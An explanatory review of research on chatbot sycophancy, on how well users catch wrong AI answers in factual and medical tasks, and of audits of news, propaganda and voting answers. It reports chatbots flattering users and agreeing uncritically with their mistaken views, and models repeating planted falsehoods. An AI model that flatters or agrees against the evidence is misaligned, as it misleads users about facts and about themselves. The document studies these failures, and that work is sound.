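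A chatbot can agree with someone without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in the selection of data people see. Suppose someone tries to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 and guesses "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that offers 10, 12, 14 as another example is correct even if the real rule is "any rising numbers", but the example makes the wrong guess look more plausible. In the paper's rule-finding experiment, people who worked with an unmodified GPT model became more confident, by an average of 0.24 standard deviations.

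Sycophancy seems easier to see in other people's conversations. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read chats between a chatbot and someone else. In the two studies that compared highly sycophantic chatbots with ones that challenged the user, readers rated the first kind clearly more sycophantic. It helped that the researchers had made the two kinds very different, but the readers also had no stake in the opinions the chatbot was praising.

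The experiment with warnings about sycophancy found that flattery can still influence people who know about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* suggests that people may find it easier to discount a false claim about the world than praise, which concerns how they see themselves.

### An agreeable tone as a warning sign

Some users become suspicious when a chatbot agrees too much. Half of the students in Bo and colleagues' study recalled chatbots outside the experiment giving inconsistent answers in order to keep agreeing with them. Three students associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with wrong answers, and one said "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". Two others found a friendly tone encouraging.

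None of those three suspicious students was among the seven who recognised the sycophantic chatbot. They may have lacked the clue they relied on, because the researchers had designed the chatbots to differ in how readily they agreed, not in how much they praised. Someone who watches for gushing compliments can miss a chatbot that calmly accepts a mistaken idea and helps carry it out.

Rehani and colleagues' readers also reacted differently to each part of sycophancy. They tended to think less well of a chatbot that seemed to flatter excessively or to be eager to please, and better of one that seemed excited to talk. Their reaction to uncritical agreement was mixed. A company that removed only the behaviour people dislike might therefore cut the flattery but leave the uncritical agreement.

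Users who write about chatbot flattery online disagree about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9.5% of the discussions it examined. Some people said that constant validation had made ChatGPT's feedback meaningless, while others valued the validation as emotional support. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so these discussions can't show how many users do.

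Experience with chatbots may protect people from the effects of sycophancy without helping them spot it. In Bo and colleagues' study of students, the sycophantic chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, but those users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy.

### What newer measurements test

The best-known measurement of sycophancy is Cheng and colleagues' finding that AI models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. The figure is easy to misread because it appears to be the average of three differences in percentage points: 48 for general advice questions, 51 for Reddit posts and 47 for statements about harmful actions. On the advice questions, humans endorsed the action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. Adding 48 points gives 87% for the models, which is more than twice as often. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero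 because the test used only posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. That test can't distinguish flattery from general leniency. The measurement covers the outputs of 11 models from 2025 or earlier, not effects on users.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the outputs of 102 models from 17 companies, including models available in September 2026 such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They sent each model 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The user leaned a different way in each of the two messages, so a model that always argued for the same side would support the user only half the time. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy has shown no upward trend since 2024.

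Conlon and Schwardmann also measured effects on 1,510 Americans, using GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they compared chatting with not chatting at all. With ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, chatting shrank the gap between the decisions of people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. The gap should have grown if people had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed predicted that it would.

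The chatbots still raised counterarguments and useful facts, and people may have learned to allow for some bias in their favour. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap was about the same as without a chat, so the extra agreement cancelled the benefit but didn't push people to extremes. But most of these decisions were economic, and people may find it harder to discount a chatbot's support when they have quarrelled with a friend.

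Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured outputs and effects with GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer, the ordinary model was accurate 59.6% of the time. A version told to put accuracy above agreement was accurate 81.9% of the time, and one told to put agreement first was accurate 8.7% of the time.

In two further studies, 200 people discussed policies with one of these chatbots or a mildly sycophantic one, and 198 used one for feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though it was instructed to remain respectful. This is better evidence that candour lowers approval than Cheng and colleagues' comparison with a disapproving chatbot. The version people used made no measurable difference to the quality of their final emails and no clear difference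 to how often they changed their opinions. But with only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed modest differences.

People didn't rate chatbots more highly when they were more flattering than usual. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and the two sycophantic ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. A company may therefore have little to gain by making its chatbot more agreeable, but could still lose approval by making it less agreeable.

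## Whether users notice wrong answers

Chatbots can mislead people without flattering them, because people often ask about things they know little about and have no view of their own to compare with the answer. In an experiment that tracked people's browsing, participants checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. In a medical experiment, people who consulted chatbots were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who mostly used search engines, although the same chatbots did very well on their own.

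### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on errors by chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds might doubt the answer but follow it anyway, or check it and still miss the mistake.

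The review's table of earlier work lists 18 experiments. All of them measured reliance, but only six also measured verification, two measured skepticism, and none measured all three. So when a warning makes people follow a chatbot less often, researchers usually can't tell whether people spotted errors or just became wary.

Few of these experiments involved the kind of chatbot the review is about, and most used related tasks such as solving mazes, shopping for cars and answering trivia. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a passenger is trying to get something done and has little reason to assess accuracy. A company that advertises its chatbot as reliable may also undo the effect of its own disclaimers.

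In an experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who relied on the chatbot most tended to copy whole paragraphs and not read the task properly. They also sometimes accepted misinformation after hesitating over it.

### False health claims from a chatty assistant

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes false information more believable (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The 477 participants thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

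People who got the more conversational answers found them more credible, even when the claims were absurd. Sundar suggests that a reply to someone's exact question seems tailored to them. The conversational style also weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition.

The researchers also varied what help people had. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it, and a fourth had no help. Nearly half of the people who had a choice checked the answer. People who checked were less likely to accept the false claims. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who just saw the icon.

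People who click an optional button may already be more sceptical, though the compulsory button avoids that problem. A more serious limitation is that every answer was false, so the tool may just have made people doubt everything.

### Who checks, and what they check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, in a random pattern. One question asked which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

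Checking was a personal habit. Of 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for only some. Yet 115 wrote afterwards that they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have used other AI tools instead of websites. But whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened a website or another AI tool, so the wrong answers evidently didn't prompt much extra suspicion.

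People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to choose the correct option when the chatbot was right (the odds rose by about 70% with each standard deviation of trust) and less likely to when it was wrong (the odds fell by about 30%). However, the researchers measured trust at the end, when people who had caught the chatbot making mistakes might already have come to trust it less.

People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Across all the questions, this suspicion slightly reduced accuracy. But people rated how hard a question was for the chatbot after answering it, so some may have rated it hard because they had already found a different answer.

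Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate, partly because the researchers had chosen topics on which sources conflict and had taken the wrong answers from common misleading search results. One "wrong" answer was defensible. The researchers counted France, in 2009, as the first country to recognise internet access as a basic human right, but Estonia had given internet access a legal basis in 2000.

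People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check answers, but the evidence for this advice is thin. People were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did, and the apparent benefit was not significant when the chatbot's answer was wrong. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at such questions.

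Half of the participants used a "warm" chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues stress this effect because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). But the two estimates are almost the same size, so warmth probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Only seven people mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of them disliked it.

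Some kinds of friendliness may not have this effect. Blanchard and colleagues' table includes a quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in which, according to the paper's title, "polite AI" made people less susceptible to hallucinations.

### Medical advice from a chatbot that knows the answer

Patients often can't judge medical answers for themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical cases. For each case, participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three of the four groups had a chatbot to help them. The fourth could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

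The researchers also gave each case directly to the models. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care and listed the relevant conditions.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the full case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

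People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%. Chatbot users were right about the level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the other group.

The models' 95% success rate fell in two stages. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave incomplete information, and only seven of those 16 people added symptoms later, whereas a doctor would have asked for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients report and what a model needs. It cites a classic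 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases.

The second loss was larger. Many participants left relevant conditions out of their answers even when those conditions had come up in the conversation. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Random picks from the suggestions would have been relevant about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly able to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

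The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Someone who copied everything the chatbot suggested would therefore have scored about 69%. Some participants may have lost marks by giving a short answer when they had no strong view about which suggestion was best.

The chatbots also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one tested the chatbot's suggestions against information they had held back.

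In their public summary, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The experiment supports this for naming conditions but not for deciding where to seek care, which the groups did about equally well. Participants were also reading about imaginary patients, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse.

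In another experiment, by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, cited by Yazan and colleagues), people who had AI help with medical questions checked other sources less and were less accurate than people without it.

### Inaccurate answers that people trusted

Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to recognise good advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether people recognise bad advice in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They had 300 participants rate answers to medical questions, some from doctors on an online health platform and others from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors', and they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

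The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it sounds. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors usually answer questions on such forums voluntarily, so these replies may not be their most thorough work. Participants also rated the accurate AI answers, but not the inaccurate ones, higher than the doctors' answers. They may have had some sense of quality, though not enough to distrust the inaccurate answers.

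A written explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to experienced doctors, judged skin conditions with help from an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Among laypeople, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations would raise laypeople's overall accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

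Primary care doctors' accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, apparently because they could compare the explanation with what they already knew. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. In most everyday use the chatbot answers first, so patients rarely have a view of their own to compare with its answer.

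### Newer medical models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now more than two years old. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether patients would do better with them. One reason for caution is that when they replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, these named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

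Much of the newer work tests the chatbot's side of the conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* examines whether models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask key questions before advising. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 US Fitbit app users to one of five symptom-checking methods, some of which prompted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. The main measure was whether the right condition appeared among the chatbot's top five suggestions. This measure addresses the first problem in Bean and colleagues' experiment, that the chatbot lacked information, but not the second, that people didn't use the right suggestion when they had it.

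*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked ten laypeople to rate recent medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They rated all three favourably, with little difference between the models. The evaluation found hardly any hallucinations, so the laypeople had few to notice. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. With so few participants, this is only a hint that clarity and accuracy can conflict.

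### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

The easiest remedy is a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but there is little evidence that it helps users. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, which Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students who saw that warning followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as those who didn't. Liao and Sundar's icon was no more effective than the warning.

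Stronger warnings can make people more doubtful without making them better at finding errors. When Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source of information, general trust in AI fell, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation remained about as influential. Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people solve logic and estimation problems with a model's help, and tested three aids, one of which was a permanent disclaimer. Each aid reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some conditions, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, they were more confident after making a poor choice.

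More specific notices look more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI system tended to fail, and people became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. A clinic could warn patients that its chatbot often gets holiday opening hours wrong, so they would know what to check without being given a reason to doubt everything else. The clinic would first have to find out where its chatbot fails.

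### Stated uncertainty

Each chatbot answer could instead include a level of confidence. In the second part of their study of the calibration gap, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also varied the length, from the answer alone to a full explanation with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

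People rated answers worded with uncertainty as less likely to be right. They also had more confidence in long explanations, although length did not predict accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that companies may have encouraged convincing explanations by training models on the answers people prefer, since people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where it did, for example where the explanation included "I am not sure" and the model had assigned its answer a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so matched wording helped them notice errors and didn't just lower their confidence overall. But this was a reanalysis of answers with assigned wording,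 and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

Noticing a doubtful answer also didn't help people find the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't make their own answers more accurate. The benefit in everyday use would depend on whether people responded to "I am not sure" by looking elsewhere, which this experiment didn't allow.

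The method also needs a model that can estimate its own reliability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A chatbot that reported its own confidence could therefore reassure people about the answers that most need checking and make them doubt correct answers to easy questions. Steyvers and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the model's internal probabilities, which users normally can't see.

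### Citations and contradictions

Citations, which can make answers easier to check, have better support. In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sources also increased reliance on right answers, which suggests they did not simply make people doubt everything more.

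Law and colleagues tested a different kind of citation, for figures that a chatbot had calculated from data about visits to a website. When people moved the cursor over a figure, they saw how it was calculated. In the first of two experiments, all the claims were correct, and people rated them as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation. Ideally, citations would have both effects, but the two experiments used different tasks. Each had 90 participants divided among three types of explanation.

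A citation can help only if people look at it. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot gave working links with its answers, including the wrong ones, but these accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened. Many people searched for themselves instead. Law and colleagues' design takes less effort to use, because people don't have to leave the chat or read a long page to find the relevant sentence.

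Contradictions can also alert people to an error. In Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. Later descriptions of the experiment differ. Blanchard and colleagues say the wrong explanations already contained the inconsistencies, while Law and colleagues say the inconsistencies were highlighted for the reader. A company that wanted to copy the highlighting would need software that can find contradictions. In either case, people seem to have become warier of the wrong answers in particular. But a chatbot can also be wrong without contradicting itself, and users would then get no such warning.

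## Published audits of news, propaganda and voting answers

Many of the figures people see in the news about how often chatbots are wrong come from audits, three of which reached a wide audience. Public broadcasters tested answers about the news in 2025, a company that tracks online falsehoods regularly tests chatbots with them, and a nonprofit's study of voting answers made the news the day before the American midterms of November 2026. The headline failure rates range from 14% to 45%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

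### How the broadcasters graded news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran the first audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from what audiences were searching for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The organisers picked the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. They didn't consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

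The set-up differed from everyday use in two ways. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, which probably helped the assistants. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which may sometimes have made the answers worse. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and requested Radio France sources, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. Without that request, it might have used a more sensible source.

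The broadcasters had 271 journalists grade 2,709 answers to the 30 questions without knowing which assistant had written each one. The journalists also graded 353 answers to optional local questions, which don't count towards the main results. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could "materially mislead the reader". Project teams then checked every significant issue, so they were more likely to correct an unfair mark than to find a mistake the journalist had missed.

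Journalists grade AI answers strictly. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the new investigation had begun during his appeal. The BBC's evaluator called this materially inaccurate and unfair to the police, which is right by newsroom standards, though many readers would not care. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names keeps evaluators from favouring one over another, but they could still grade all of them too harshly.

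### Why 45% is not the share of wrong answers

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

In the study announced in the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant issue of any kind, including a missing source or too little context. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The press release's headline gives 45% as how often assistants misrepresent the news, but more than half of the answers it counts (25 of every 45) had no significant accuracy problem.

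The true share of answers that misrepresent the news is probably somewhere between 20% and 45%. It could be above 20% because an assistant can attribute a claim to a broadcaster that never made it, or present a columnist's opinion as fact, and a journalist might mark this under a heading other than accuracy. It is probably below 45% because an answer that gives no source may still represent the news well. The study doesn't support the often-repeated claim that assistants are "wrong 45% of the time". The 20% also leaves out inaccuracies that the journalists considered minor. If minor issues of all kinds are included, 81% of answers had some problem.

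Gemini accounts for a good part of the 45% headline figure. Its own rate was 76%, while the other three assistants averaged 34%. Because the four gave almost equal numbers of answers, Gemini raised the overall rate by about ten points, mostly through poor sourcing. Without it, the rate of significant sourcing issues would fall from 31% to 18%. All four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

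The results depended even more on the questions than on the assistants. Excluding sourcing problems, significant issues appeared in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. An audit made up of questions like the last one would have found a much lower overall rate.

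"Is Türkiye in the EU?" had a failure rate of 18%, which seems high for a question with a simple answer. This may be partly because an answer can get the main point right and still fail. The accuracy grade also covers quotations, and Perplexity's reply to one German broadcaster included an altered quotation from the European Parliament. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. Such errors matter to journalists, but a reader who only wanted to know whether Türkiye is in the EU might still have been correctly informed.

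### Comparing one year with the next

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, but the rounds are not fully comparable. The first used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which would tend to hide an improvement. The organisers also had to fix the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, on which assistants do badly. That would tend to exaggerate an improvement.

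Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. By a rough calculation, a drop of this size could be due to chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The improvement was clearer in other areas, such as separating opinion from fact, where significant issues fell from 12% to 3%.

All these figures come from old products, so quoting 45% as the rate for today's chatbots assumes that more than a year of new models has made no difference. When tested, ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Free ChatGPT had already moved to a version of GPT-5 when the study came out in October 2025. The EBU said at the time that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

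### NewsGuard and the chatbots that stopped refusing

NewsGuard is a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sites. It regularly tests whether ten leading chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

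| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions, and 18 is 26% of 69. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false claims therefore rose by about a third rather than doubling. Good answers also rose, from 51% to 65% of all questions.

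Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how bad a refusal is. Someone who asks about a rumour and gets no answer hasn't been misled, but may well turn to a less reliable source. The failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count as failures, but nearly doubled, as reported in the headline, if they count as harmless. NewsGuard describes this trade-off, though not in the title, and blames the change on the chatbots now searching the web, where they treat unreliable sites as credible.

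In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard counted refusals toward the favorable result. It collected 570 answers about 19 false stories from a Russian network of websites, some of which posed as American local papers. It reported that 389 answers (68%) contained no misinformation, but 144 of these were refusals and only 245 (43% of the total) debunked the story. The broadcasters' study avoided this problem by leaving refusals out of the grading, though this made little difference because there were only 17 in 3,113 questions.

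### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

In August 2026, the American public radio network NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a report on a test it had run with NewsGuard. The chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, a better result than in NewsGuard's audit the year before.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with a fact-check of each. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question about whether it had happened and a second question that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and NPR collected results from four search engines.

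NPR graded each answer on three criteria: whether it started with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three was a debunk, and one that met none was a complete fail. Any other answer was "muddled", which also counted as a failure.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only failures to challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this standard, which is lenient for both. A search engine could pass even if its only good link was near the bottom of the page, where many people would never click it. The comparison therefore reflects what a diligent reader could have found more than what an ordinary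 reader would have believed.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the results themselves. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. More Americans read these summaries than use chatbots.

### What happens when every claim is false

All 15 stories in NPR's test were false, so the failure rate applies only to questions about planted falsehoods. Suppose a chatbot fails on 25% of such questions and on 3% of other news questions, and that one news question in 200 is about a planted falsehood. Its overall failure rate would then be 3.1%. (The 3% and the one in 200 are hypothetical.) NewsGuard's 35% in 2025 likewise doesn't estimate how often chatbots get the news wrong, though the phrase "false claims to news prompts more than one third of the time" is easy to read that way.

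A test without true stories also can't detect false alarms, in which a chatbot dismisses something true. In the broadcasters' study, for example, a Finnish journalist asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two had just spent nine months on a mission planned for eight days, but Gemini replied that none had been stuck and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. The EBU treats this as an error, but a checker who assumed that the question's premise was false would have marked the answer correct.

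The choice of stories also affects the results, because the tests use so few. In NPR's test, each story accounts for 12 of the 180 chatbot answers, so a single story that fooled every chatbot would move the rate by almost seven points. When NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten pro-China claims, the chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). A single claim could move that rate by up to ten points.

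The selection of stories could push the rate up or down. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as they tend to be for a new propaganda story. But Wack and others also found that fact-checks can greatly improve chatbots' answers once they enter the training data, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story. If the chatbots could find these fact-checks online, the test was easier than one on falsehoods that nobody has debunked yet.

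Chatbots gave very different answers about a false petition story from Taiwan. In NPR's English-language test, ChatGPT pointed out that the number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. In another 2026 audit, which included prompts in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that Copilot answered a question about the petition by citing a fake news site that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

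### Google's objections to the propaganda test

Google told NPR that it disagreed with the method. It said that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. NPR's article includes no reply from NewsGuard.

The first objection partly holds for the overall failure rate, because an answer that opened badly but reached the right conclusion still counted as a failure. It holds less well for the comparison with search engines, which counted only answers that never challenged the falsehood. NPR gives an example of why an answer with a buried correction might deserve to fail. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. The sixth paragraph of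 the answer did mention that official confirmation was lacking. Wack thought such a caveat was better than none, but a weak excuse if people have to scroll past repeated disinformation to reach it.

As far as anyone can tell, people rarely ask the tested questions, but that has no bearing on the quality of the answers. Car makers could raise the same objection to crash tests. Someone who does ask about the monastery gets the tested answer, and it hardly matters to them how many others asked.

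After NPR shared the failures, Bing stopped generating summaries for those queries, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. These changes help anyone who asks the same questions, but repeating the test with them would show an improvement that might not extend to the next false story. Auditors therefore need new questions each time, which makes results harder to compare across years.

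The results of sourcing audits also depend on whether they count claims or answers. NPR cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources. A study for *The New York Times*, cited in States United's *AI and Elections*, put the rate of unsupported answers at 37% to 56%, depending on the model. Both findings can be right. If an answer makes five claims and each has a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, about 45% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, so neither figure is a rate of false statements.

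### One in seven voting answers

In the third audit, researchers put real voters' practical questions about voting to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the audit from Dewey Square Group, a consultancy. McQue reported the results for NPR on 2 November, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises that report. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

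Again, error rates varied widely between products. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each product gave the same number of answers, the five products other than Claude and Copilot averaged about 8%. Claude's mistakes included registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so voters who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

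Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the study through its API, which lets software send questions directly to the model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar.

Bot Mutiny's account gives no figures for either side, so the dispute is hard to settle from outside. Anthropic has a point in principle, because a chatbot on a company's website comes with default instructions that a developer may not use. Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to improve its handling of requests for voting advice. But that change concerns whom to vote for, not when to register, and "may not have been active" is a weaker claim than saying the website gives better answers. The nonprofit's comparison addresses the right question,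 and publishing it would help. The dispute affects Claude's figure far more than the overall one. Without Claude, the rate for the other six products is still about 11%.

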